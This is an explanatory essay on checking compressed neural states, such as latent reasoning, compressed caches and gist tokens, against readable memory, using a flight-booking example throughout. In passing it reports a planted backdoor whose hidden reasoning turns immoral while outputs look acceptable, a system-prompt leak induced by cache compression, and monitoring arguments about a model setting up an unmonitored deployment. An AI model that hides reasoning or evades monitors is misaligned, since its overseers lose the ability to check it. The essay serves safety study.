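# Tying compressed neural states back to readable memory

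## What compressed state is and what it means to check it against memory

A neural network that works through a long task has to carry information from one step to the next, such as what the user asked for, what a search returned, and which options it has already discarded. Language models have so far kept much of this working state as text, which a person can read. A growing number of designs keep it as vectors, long lists of numbers that the network can use directly but a person can't read. A *latent state* consists of such vectors, whose individual numbers have no meaning fixed in advance. *Explicit memory* is a stored record, such as a text, a table or a set of labelled items, that someone can read and check without the network that uses it.

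Vectors are compact, and a model can compute on them without generating text. But a vector can lose an item and still look much the same. Checking the vector against a readable record can expose the loss, but this is hard, mostly because someone must first work out what the vector contains.

For example, a traveller might ask an automated assistant to book a flight to Lisbon on 14 May, spend no more than 900 euros, and tell the airline about a peanut allergy. The assistant then searches, compares fares and fills in forms over many steps. It needs the allergy information only on the last page of the last form, so it has to retain it through all the earlier steps.

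### From words to vectors

A language model cuts the request into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and sends the vectors up through a stack of *layers*. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position and mixes in information from earlier positions. The results are *hidden vectors*, or hidden states. At the top of the stack the model turns the last hidden vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write this as

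$$H_t = \text{Transformer}(E_t), \qquad P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Here $E_t$ is the list of embeddings up to position $t$, $H_t$ holds the top-layer hidden vectors for those positions, and $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$. The matrix $W$ gives each vocabulary token a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

To use information from earlier positions, a layer computes two more vectors for each of them, a key that later positions are matched against and a value that holds the content those positions receive. The software stores these vectors in a *key-value cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. By the time the assistant reaches the airline's form, the cache holds keys and values for "peanut" at every layer.

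Nobody can read these vectors either. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that their individual dimensions don't correspond in any straightforward way to features a human would recognise, so there is no "allergy" number to look up. But an ordinary cache is computed from a text that still exists, and anyone with the model and the transcript can recompute it. The problem is more serious when the text no longer exists or the model never wrote it.

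### The same booking in three forms

As text, the assistant's state might read:

> Flight to Lisbon, 14 May. Budget 900 euros. Passenger has a peanut allergy; tell the airline.

As a table:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Destination | Lisbon |
| Date | 14 May |
| Budget | 900 euros |
| Allergy | Peanut |

As a vector, with invented numbers, it might begin (0.41, −1.27, 0.08, 2.33, …) and go on like that for thousands of entries.

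Now suppose the allergy is left out. Anyone who has the request will notice that a sentence is missing from the text. The omission is easier to spot in the table because the "Allergy" row is still there with an empty cell, so even a clerk who never saw the request would know to ask. The vector now begins (0.39, −1.31, 0.11, 2.30, …). It is the same length as before and has no blank. Its numbers have changed a little, but they would also change if the traveller had phrased the request differently, so the change alone doesn't show that something is missing.

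Watching the assistant's replies may not help much, since it would write "Booked for 14 May, 845 euros" in either case. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) gives an example of different states behind similar outputs. Ramjee trained a small model (GPT-2, 124 million parameters) to reason in vectors about social situations, and planted a trigger that switched its hidden reasoning to an immoral line while its stated actions stayed acceptable. The model chose the moral action in 94.2% of test cases without the trigger and in 91.7% with it. The difference showed clearly in its actions only when a second trigger was added to the first, and the moral share fell to 12.4%. Because the model was small and Ramjee planted the split, the result establishes that such a gap can exist but not how often one arises by itself.

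People who build latent systems would object that text is the lossy format. Yu and colleagues argue that forcing a continuous state into a finite vocabulary discards fine-grained uncertainty and anything else that is hard to put into words, whereas a vector keeps it. That seems right, but the vector is faithful only to the network's own earlier computation. If that computation had already lost the information about the allergy, a perfect copy of it will lack that information too.

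### Where vectors take the place of text

*Context* is one such place. Keeping a long transcript in context takes a lot of computing resources, so a system may compress it into a few vectors. Hao and colleagues mention recurrent memory transformers, an earlier design that reads a long text in segments and passes a small set of memory vectors from each segment to the next. If the traveller's request is in the first segment, the allergy it mentions reaches the fifth only if the memory vectors carry it there.

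Commercial systems also compress context, though not necessarily into vectors. When a conversation passes a set length, OpenAI's service can replace older material with an encrypted item that OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The interface specification Open Responses (2026) describes the contents as a "compaction summary", so they may be ordinary text before encryption. According to documentation that a user quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the service keeps the user's messages word for word and replaces assistant messages, tool calls and tool results with the encrypted item. The traveller's own sentence about peanuts would therefore stay readable, but an allergy that the assistant had looked up in a customer profile would not, because it would be a tool result.

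*Reasoning* is the place with the most research behind it. Models usually reason by writing a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that they then read back on the way to an answer: the morning flight costs 845 euros, the limit is 900, so it fits. In *latent reasoning* the model passes vectors from step to step and leaves the words out. The standard example is Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), the method Hao and colleagues introduced. A special marker at position $i$ switches the model into latent mode. From there it takes its last hidden vector and puts it straight into the slot where the next token's embedding would go, so that the input becomes

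$$E_t = [e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}]$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. Another marker returns the model to ordinary text. One vector can keep several next steps open at once, say the morning flight and the evening flight, where a written chain would usually commit to one.

How these vectors are trained affects what can be read from them later. Hao and colleagues start from written solutions and, stage by stage, replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ vectors, where $c is the number of vectors per step. They score the model only on the remaining text. They note that this trains the vectors to help predict what comes after, not to compress the steps they replaced. If a vector replaced "the passenger has a peanut allergy", training would push it to keep the allergy only if the later text depended on it.

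Other methods stay closer to words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, in which a student model that reasons in vectors learns to match, at chosen steps, the hidden states of a teacher model that writes out its reasoning. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes Soft Thinking, which feeds a probability-weighted mixture of vocabulary embeddings back into the model, so an observer could at least list the words in the mixture and their weights.

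*Recurrent depth* also hides reasoning, by running the same layers several times before the model produces a token. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a four-layer model runs layers 2 and 3 three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the data get eight layers of processing. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) introduced a real model of this type, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn, as a proof of concept. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), Huginn improves on reasoning benchmarks with up to 50 loops. The loops take time, and a standard cache stores keys and values for each layer in each loop, so memory use grows with the loop count.

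Coconut's vectors take up positions in the sequence, as written tokens would, whereas looping adds no positions, according to a comparison in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026). A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between one word and the next. An anonymously sourced report in The Information says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping. If that is correct, the technique is already in use outside research. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report and answered that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

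*Memory* that outlasts a single piece of reasoning can also be stored as vectors. Yu and colleagues describe MemGen, which gives an agent a latent memory in which planning, procedural and working memory emerge without explicit supervision. No part of it is set aside in advance for a particular kind of fact, such as allergies. A smaller example is BDH-CQ, an experimental puzzle-solving model that the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita covered in *AI może myśleć bez słów* ("AI can think without words"). It updates a fixed-size memory with each worked example.

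### Regrounding

*Regrounding* means comparing a latent state with explicit memory and correcting or replacing the state where they disagree. The term is not settled, and papers describe much the same operation as reconstruction (rebuilding the source), expansion (unfolding a short state into a longer one), verification (testing a claim) or clean-up (replacing a noisy vector with the nearest known one).

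Checking a compressed state against memory takes three operations. First, a person or program reads the state, for instance by having a decoder list the constraints it can find in the vector: Lisbon, 14 May, 900 euros. Next, they compare that list with a record, here the traveller's original message, and find that the allergy is missing. Finally, they correct or replace the state. Correcting a table would mean typing one word into one cell, but a vector has no such cell. Researchers can push a vector in a chosen direction, but they would need to know which direction stands for a peanut allergy and what else changes along with it. It is safer to discard the vector and compute a new one from the message, if the message is still available.

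Each operation can go wrong separately. The decoder may miss an allergy that the vector holds, or wrongly list one because travellers often have them. The record may be out of date. If the traveller raised the budget to 1,100 euros and told the assistant, but the file was not updated, regrounding would replace a correct state with a wrong one.

### Bottlenecks and parallel readouts

A readable description can stand in two quite different relations to the computation it describes.

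```
Bottleneck:        request → layers → written note → layers → booking

Parallel readout:  request → layers → vector → layers → booking


│


└→ description
```

A *bottleneck* is a point that all information must pass through to reach later computation. If the written note lacks the allergy, the booking step cannot use it, and adding it to the note makes it available again. A *parallel readout* is a description produced from a latent state without changing that state. The description may omit an allergy that the vector still carries, or include one that the booking step ignores, and editing the description does not affect later steps. Coconut allows a parallel readout. The model has no defined next word in latent mode, but one can still compute $\text{softmax}(W h_t)$ to see which words score highest (Hao et al.).

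Chain of thought is a loose bottleneck while the original request remains in context. Later layers can draw on the request directly, so the model may still account for the allergy even if its note omits it. The note becomes a strict bottleneck when the system removes everything else from the context. The cache also lets later positions use hidden vectors from earlier ones, which may hold conclusions that no token expresses. However, an ordinary model cannot send a result from its top layer back to the bottom without writing a token. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no interpretable point, and both Coconut and recurrent depth can increase it.

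### What an inspector may want

People who ask for an inspectable state may be asking for any of four things:

- To read the state. Does it hold an allergy, and to what?
- To recover its source. "Allergy: peanut" is readable, but it no longer has the instruction to tell the airline.
- To trace where an item came from. The 900 euros might be the traveller's own limit or a default from a company policy, and the two call for different treatment if the fare comes to 910.
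- To know that nothing outside the visible state affected the result. The assistant may have passed over a cheaper airline for a reason that appears in no note.

Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others. The table above is readable but doesn't show where any entry came from. An archived transcript preserves every word of the source but doesn't show which words the model used. The last property is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about everything the inspector did not see. A parallel readout cannot establish it, however accurate the description is.

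Five approaches try to supply some of this. The first has the model write its intermediate state in words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The second keeps the original record alongside the compressed state and returns to it when the details matter. The third tests a latent state by trying to rebuild the source from it. The fourth builds the state from discrete, named parts, so there is less to decipher. The fifth lets the model use any vectors and translates them into text afterwards.

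## What a compressed vector can lose and which guarantees go with it

Compression destroys information for good when two different histories end in the same state. Suppose that a traveller with a peanut allergy and a traveller without one leave the booking assistant in the same state. From then on the assistant will treat them alike, and no decoder can work out from that state which of the two the assistant is serving. Such collisions are unavoidable when there are more possible histories than possible states.

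### Counting histories

A state of $B$ bits can take at most $2^B$ different values. If there are more than $2^B$ possible histories, at least two of them must share a value. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this into a bound for recurrent models, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a state of fixed size. The task is to read a string of $L$ tokens and then repeat it. Once the model has finished reading, everything it writes depends on the state it is in, so each state leads to one output string. With $|S|$ possible states it can write at most $|S|$ different strings, but a vocabulary of $D$ tokens allows $D^L$ inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, then

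$$\Pr(\text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

The error therefore exceeds one half whenever the state has fewer than $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits. More parameters or better training can't change this. An ordinary transformer avoids this limit because its key-value cache grows with the text.

Real requests are more predictable than random strings. Yu and colleagues argue that most tokens in a written chain of thought serve grammar and coherence but add little substance, and a model that can predict those tokens doesn't need to store them. Jelassi and colleagues tested two families of trained models, the recurrent Mamba and the transformer Pythia, on copying natural passages and the same passages with the words shuffled. Both did worse on the shuffled text, but Mamba's performance fell further, and its largest version copied none of the 300-token shuffled strings correctly. The bound probably matters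 less for the conversational parts of a booking request than for a passport number.

### Raw size and readable content

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each contains 65,536 bits. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,256 needs about 17 bits, so the vector can hold at most about 3,860 arbitrary tokens, or several pages of text.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this capacity a language model can use. They froze a model's weights, placed one vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector separately for each text until the model could predict the text from it. They counted a length as decodable if the model got more than 99% of the tokens right. For Llama-3.1-8B, which takes vectors of 4,096 numbers, the limit was 1,568 tokens.

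Part of that success comes from the model's own knowledge of English. To isolate the vector's contribution, Kuratov and colleagues computed how many fewer bits the model needed to encode a text once it had the vector. On passages from old books, the reduction was about 4,866 bits, or 7% of the vector's raw size. On random words, the model could decode only 792 tokens, but the reduction was similar, about 4,541 bits.

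How much text can be recovered from a vector also depends on the model that decodes it. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B take input vectors of the same size, but Pythia could decode 160 tokens from one vector and Llama could decode 512.

Encoders that compress a text directly, as a working assistant would have to, usually manage no more than about 10 tokens per vector without loss. Kuratov and colleagues found vectors that hold far more, but they used a slow search that used the original text, so their result doesn't show that an ordinary encoder would find such vectors.

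Jelassi and colleagues had already seen the same gap in recurrent models. They note that 1,000 numbers at 32 bits can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary. Yet when they trained models to copy strings of up to 50 letters, the recurrent models' accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. They also gave trained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). These 2024 results come from small models, and Jelassi and colleagues recommended hybrids that add attention to a recurrent state.

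One of their experiments helps explain when small states work. Models had to find a short sequence in a longer string and report what came next. When the short sequence came first, the recurrent models succeeded on strings of every tested length because they could ignore everything that didn't match. When it came last, they failed on strings longer than those in training. Similarly, an assistant could manage with a very small memory if it knew from the start that the final form would ask about allergies, but it usually doesn't know what the form will ask.

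Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, made this precise for a transformer's cache. Their compressor replaces the full cache $P$ with a smaller one, $\hat{P}$, which keeps at most $K$ key-value pairs and may weight them differently. Its error is

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \nu} \left\| \text{Att}(q \mid P) - \text{Att}(q \mid \hat{P}) \right\|^2$$

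where $q$ is a query (the vector that a later token matches against the stored keys), $\text{Att}$ is what attention returns for it, and $\nu$ describes which queries will come. They proved that once attention can pick out single tokens sharply, a compressor that doesn't know $\nu$ cannot uniformly beat random sampling of the tokens, however redundant the cache is. A compressor that knows $\nu$ can do much better.

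This is a worst-case result for a single attention head, and methods that guess future queries often work well in practice, as Haverbeck and colleagues acknowledge. But the error is averaged over queries, so an item that matters only to a rare query gets little weight, even when the compressor has exact information about future queries. The allergy, which is needed only for the last page of the last form, seems to be such an item.

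### What a state may safely forget

Since some merging is inevitable, it would help to know which histories a model can merge without harm. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?*, answer that it may merge those with the same future. They define two states $h$ and $h'$ as equivalent when every future test has the same expected outcome from both:

$$h \sim h' \iff \mathbb{E}[Y_w \mid h] = \mathbb{E}[Y_w \mid h'] \quad \text{for every test } w$$

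One test might be to present the airline's form and see whether the assistant mentions an allergy. Grouping equivalent states gives the *predictive quotient*, which keeps every distinction that can affect the future and drops the rest. "I'm allergic to peanuts, please tell the airline" and "Tell the airline about my peanut allergy" can fall into one group, but a request that leaves out the allergy must go in a different one.

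The definition limits how much noise a correction can remove from a state. If $k$ independent directions in a state of $d$ numbers affect the future, a correction that preserves behaviour can remove at most $d-k$ directions around a given point. Zhang and Xu illustrate this with a simulated state of three numbers, one holding a memory and two holding noise. The error in the memory was 0.108 when they shrank only the noise and 0.574 when they shrank all three numbers evenly.

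They also proved that exact repair is possible for a finite list of values, such as "allergy" and "no allergy", but not for a continuous range. To guarantee recovery after any disturbance up to size $\epsilon$, each stored value needs a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around it that overlaps no other value's ball. Only countably many such balls fit into the space, and a continuous range has uncountably many values. An estimate of how likely the fare is to rise can therefore drift slightly without the error being detectable from the state alone.

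A state can meet Zhang and Xu's standard and still lack information an auditor needs. Suppose the allergy came either from the traveller's message or from an old customer profile. The airline's form records only whether there is an allergy, so the booking proceeds identically in both cases and the model may compress them to the same state. If the traveller complains months later that the airline holds medical information she never gave, an auditor can't determine from that state where the assistant got it.

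Adding "Who supplied this?" to the list of future tests would keep the two histories apart, but somebody has to think of the question before the compression happens. Zhang and Xu's "audit" checks a shorter list of future tests against a fixed one, so it covers the origin of a fact only if someone has put a question about origin on the fixed list. Training that rewards a vector only for helping to predict later text, as Coconut's does, leaves the same gap.

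### Instructions and details that go missing

Published averages for compressed caches look reassuring. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) reports that a method called ZipCache made the cache about five times smaller for a 0.38% drop in accuracy, and that another, MPOQ, saved about 75% of the memory with almost no loss by storing each number in 4 bits. The survey estimates that caches can feasibly be made 4 to 20 times smaller.

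A compression method can have a small average loss and still fail completely on a few inputs. *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) describes a search for harmless prompts on which compression reduces accuracy by more than a set share. The search found these prompts even for methods with a minor average loss. More accurate methods had fewer of them but still had some, and summarisation and question answering were the most vulnerable tasks.

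Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested how five compression methods affect prompts with several instructions, using Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. All five methods evict tokens, which means deleting their keys and values. The 541 test prompts contained instructions that a program can check, such as a required language for the answer. As the researchers evicted more of the cache, accuracy fell much sooner for some kinds of instruction than for others. Under the first method they tried, the language instruction was among those for which accuracy fell early, although the model had almost always followed it at low compression.

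Their main case study used a system prompt, the text that an operator places before every conversation. The prompt contained a *defence*, which told the model not to reveal its instructions, and a *directive*, which told it how to answer. The researchers then asked the model to repeat all its instructions. With little compression, it mostly refused. With more, it still followed the directive quite well but also recited it when asked. As with the missing allergy, the model still did its main job but lost a side condition. At very high compression, it leaked less again because it had lost the text it would have leaked.

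To find the cause, Chen and colleagues measured the share of entries that each method kept from each part. StreamingLLM, for example, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones and deletes everything in between. When the defence came first, it lost far more of its entries than the directive did. Swapping the order shifted much, but not all, of the damage to the directive.

They tried two remedies: protecting chosen words from eviction, and evicting the same share of each instruction. They scored each remedy by averaging the gain in accuracy and the reduction in leakage over settings that evicted 40% to 70% of the cache. On Llama3, equal shares improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 but another method, H2O, by only 0.006, which is less than the stated uncertainty. Equal shares also require someone to mark where one instruction ends and the next begins. Evicting evenly isn't enough if the method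 picks the wrong tokens, which is why K-Norm still lost a lot of accuracy even though it evicted the most evenly of the five methods.

*Gist tokens* are another way to compress context. The model learns to condense a passage into the internal vectors of a few special tokens, then uses those vectors when it processes later text. According to *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025), the original design discards the original context, so the question and the answer can attend only to the gist tokens. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), which introduced the method, includes an example of a lost detail. The prompt asked for one category from a list that included "Arts & Culture", and the model using gist tokens answered "Culture".

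The most detailed measurements also come from earlier in the method's history. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, trained Llama3.1-8B to compress long texts at several ratios. The scores below are for the best of the three designs they compared. "Exact recall" means synthetic tasks in which the model must return planted items precisely.

| Original tokens per gist token | Exact recall | Answering from retrieved documents | Questions on long documents |
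|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 93.9 | 61.8 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 60.6 | 40.3 |
| 8 | 26.9 | 57.6 | 40.2 |
| 16 | 13.8 | 55.4 | 40.4 |
| 32 | 11.9 | 53.1 | 37.6 |

A developer who tested only what the last column measures would conclude that 16-fold compression barely reduces performance. Deng and colleagues also list summarisation among the tasks that compression doesn't noticeably affect, which seems generous, since their score for it falls from 23.8 to 16.7 at a ratio of 8.

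They then tested which details disappear. They added a sentence to a document about the special food of either the document's own subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At a compression ratio of 4, this choice made no difference. At a ratio of 8, the model recovered the food in 50.7% of cases when the sentence was about the document's subject and in 35.8% when it was about Mr. Tree. A peanut allergy mentioned in a long exchange about fares is arguably closer to the unrelated case.

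The model also did poorly on long identifiers. When it had to return a 32-digit code, its accuracy over all 32 digits was less than half its accuracy over the first four. Once the full-attention model had found the start of the code, it could copy the rest without trouble.

Deng and colleagues worked with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and expected that larger ones might lose less. They found that compressed models predict text worst just after the start of each new segment, where they depend most on what came before, and *UniGist* (2025) later reported the same pattern in another gist model.

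### Lost, or only unread

When a compressed model fails to mention the allergy, the vector may have lost it, or may still contain it in a form that the model can't read back. If the allergy is lost, somebody has to return to the original message or ask the traveller again. If it is still in the vector, a better decoder might find it, but until then it may affect the network's output without the inspector seeing it.

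Deng and colleagues trained two decoders, a single transformer layer and a full 8-billion-parameter model, to rebuild the original text from the same kind of gist vectors. At a compression ratio of 4, the small decoder got 53.9% of the tokens right and the large one 77.3%. At a ratio of 8, the figures were 19.2% and 39.9%. Someone with only the small decoder might have assumed that a good deal of recoverable text was lost.

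It is hard to say how much, because a large language model is also better at guessing and could fill in "allergy" after "peanut" without the vector. Deng and colleagues report raw accuracy, so some of the difference between the decoders may come from guessing. Kuratov and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting what the model predicts correctly without a vector. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* includes a similar comparison, with a model that answers without any context.

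The large decoder's failure on the remaining 22.7% of tokens does not prove that the vector lost them, because another decoder might recover them. Beating the no-vector baseline does prove that the vector contains some information. Proving a loss requires either two different histories that produce the same state or a counting argument that such histories must exist.

Training the compressor differently can also help. Deng and colleagues added a training objective that rewarded each gist token for reproducing the snippet it stood for, and exact recall at a compression ratio of 4 rose from 40.6 to 62.0. So the vectors could hold more detail than the original training had put in them. *UniGist* suggests one reason the original training fell short. In natural text, most tokens attend little to earlier chunks, so a model trained chunk by chunk gets little practice in using compressed context.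 But retraining improves only the vectors the model makes afterwards, so it can't restore a detail, such as an allergy, that an existing vector has already lost.

### Why proofs depend on the decoder

Formal verification means proving that a system has a stated property in every case the proof covers. The property has to be a *predicate*, a condition that is either true or false of a given state. For the booking table, the predicate could be "if the Allergy cell is not empty, the airline's form contains its content", which a program can check exactly. For the vector $h$, someone must first train a decoder $g$ that turns it into a claim such as "allergy: peanut", and the check applies to $g(h)$. A proof about $g(h)$ holds for the state only to the extent that the decoder is right.

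Zhang and Xu worked out how this dependence looks in one case, where a program corrects a recurrent state and wants a guarantee that the correction hasn't changed the state's meaning. Their certificate requires

$$\xi + 2\tau < \Omega$$

Here $\xi$ is the change that a learned predictor detects when the program corrects the state, and $\tau$ is the predictor's largest error. The safety margin $\Omega$ is the smallest difference, on a short list of tests, between any two states that differ by at least $\delta$ on the full list. If the inequality holds, the correction changed the outcome of every test on the full list by less than $\delta$. The error counts twice because the predictor may be wrong both before and after the correction. With a poor predictor, $2\tau$ alone exceeds the margin, so the correction can't be certified even if it did no harm.

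They obtained such certificates for a simulated pendulum, using nine tests of whether the pole would stay upright. The margin was 0.396, and the predictor errors for three kinds of network lay between 0.141 and 0.168, so all three passed. But $\delta$ was 0.80 on outcomes that run from 0 to 1, so the certificate still allows a correction to change the probability of one of these events by almost 80 percentage points. Obtaining even this guarantee took 337,500 simulated trials. For small margins, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to $\Omega^{-(k+2)}$, where $k$ is again the number of independent directions that matter. With four such directions and a margin of 0.25, their schedule requires about 10 billion trials, so it is hard to see how the method could scale to the state of a language model.

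The certificate also needs a bound on the predictor's worst error across the range it covers, whereas people usually report a decoder's average accuracy. Zhang and Xu prove that if the data include no states from some region, nobody can certify that region from the data without further assumptions. A decoder that has been very accurate on ordinary bookings has no guarantee of accuracy for the first passenger with an unusual medical condition.

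Small error rates also add up. Suppose a booking is correct only if a decoder reads 100 separate items correctly, and it reads each one correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

So 63% of bookings would contain at least one mistake. To get every item right in 99% of bookings, the decoder would need to be about 99.99% reliable on each item.

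The errors are unlikely to be independent, because all 100 readings come from one decoder and one vector. Chen and colleagues saw eviction remove much of a single instruction together, and the models that Deng and colleagues tested tended to lose their place partway through a code. This kind of correlation raises the chance of a perfect booking above 37%. At one extreme, all the errors coincide, so 99% of bookings are perfect and the other 1% are wrong in every item. At the other extreme, the errors never coincide, so each of the 100 items is wrong in a different 1% of bookings and every booking contains exactly one error.

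If we don't know how the errors are related, we can guarantee only that the chance of a perfect booking is at least $1 - 100 \times 0.01 = 0$. Zhang and Xu also add failure probabilities when they combine the risk in their trials with the risk in their predictor, but they add only two small risks, so the resulting bound is still useful.

Running the same decoder on the same vector again will usually reproduce the same mistake, so an independent check needs another source, such as a decoder with different training or the traveller's original message. A program that compares 100 cells in a table with 100 cells in a reference record doesn't have this problem, though it still depends on the record being right.

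## The case for writing intermediate state in words

An inspector needs a decoder to check a vector, and the check is only as good as the decoder. If the booking assistant instead writes "Passenger has a peanut allergy; tell the airline" and works from that sentence, the inspector can read it. People who want long computations to pass through text also make the stronger claim that today's language models have to write when a task is hard enough. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quote a short version from Korbak and colleagues, "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks", and turn it into a number that can be calculated.

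The claim rests on the fact that an ordinary transformer can return a result from its top layer to the bottom only by writing a token. Suppose planning a trip takes 300 layers of steps that each depend on the one before, such as pricing the outward flight, working out what is left of a 900-euro budget, finding a return flight for that sum, and checking that the dates still work. A model with 60 layers needs five passes, so it has to write down at least four intermediate results. Only dependent steps count towards the 300 layers, because the model could compare thousands of fares in parallel in one pass without writing anything.

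Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that many of the actions people fear most from AI models would take a long series of steps, each depending on earlier ones. For example, a model that wanted to set up an unmonitored deployment inside its developer's systems would probably have to draft and revise a plan. If so, part of the planning would have to appear in the text the model writes, where a monitor could catch it.

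### Measuring depth

One could simply count layers, but then someone has to decide whether a normalisation step is a layer and whether an attention layer counts for more than a plain linear one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use *circuit depth*, a measure from the theory of computation. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, with wires that run from one gate to the next and never back. A gate may add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function such as a square root to one number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. It is also roughly the time the calculation would take if every gate had its own processor, so work done in parallel doesn't increase it. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$,

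$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{Length}(P)$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits that compute the same function as the network, and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The size of the circuits may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without that limit, a gigantic table of stored answers could stand in for a long computation.

Someone then marks the nodes that a person can read, including the input and the output. In an ordinary language model these are the tokens. Each marked node $u$ is a function $f^u$ of the nearest marked nodes before it, and

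$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u} \; \text{Depth}(f^u_\theta)$$

so the count starts again at every readable token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero. Because a gate takes at most two numbers, adding four numbers takes two levels of gates. The first level adds two pairs, and the second adds the two sums. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ levels.

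| Layer | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Nine is the depth of this particular wiring, so it is an upper bound on the minimum depth. The minimum is 1, because the network computes a piecewise linear function from one number to one number, and the rules allow any such function as a single gate. Networks with thousands of inputs have no such shortcut, but finding their minimum depth is probably intractable, so the published depths of language models are upper bounds too. A low bound limits what a model can compute between tokens, but a model with a high bound may not use all of that depth.

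For Google's Gemma 3 models, with input and output tokens as the readable nodes, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand:

| Model | Layers | Bound for a text of $T$ tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

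In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend to only the last 512 tokens and contribute 169 each. The other four attend to the whole text and contribute 181 each at maximum length. The embedding and output steps add 48. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the total.

The researchers also published a program that computes such bounds in seconds, though its results are about 28% higher than bounds worked out by hand. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and got a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth. However, their test model also had fewer layers than Gemma (28 versus 48) and a shorter input (512 tokens versus 128,000), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the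 experts.

Whether a bound of this size makes writing necessary is partly conjecture. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time have no shallow circuits, including a standard form of planning in which an agent chooses a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. Such results concern what happens as problems grow without limit, so an inspector can't use them to determine whether a particular plan fits inside a depth of 4,490.

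### How depth grows in other designs

The same method gives the growth rates below for other designs. These rates omit constant factors. $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width (how many numbers each vector has), $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of latent reasoning steps.

| Design | Longest path with no readable node | Growth of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes text | Up the layers once | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
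| Recurrent network | Up the layers and along the tokens | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Latent chain of thought | Up the layers once per latent step | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Persistent opaque memory | Through every earlier round of reading and writing | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

Doubling the length of a text barely changes a transformer's depth, but it nearly doubles a recurrent network's depth when the input is long. In a latent chain of thought, each extra step adds a full pass through the layers.

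Persistent memory sets no fixed limit on the depth of unreadable computation, because it outlasts the conversation. If the booking assistant stores a vector for each customer and computes a new one from the old one at each booking, then after a hundred bookings the stored vector is the product of a hundred rounds of computation that nobody could read. One could still bound the depth by counting the writes, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such bounds to be too high to reassure anyone. If the assistant kept the customer's profile as text, the memory would add no depth.

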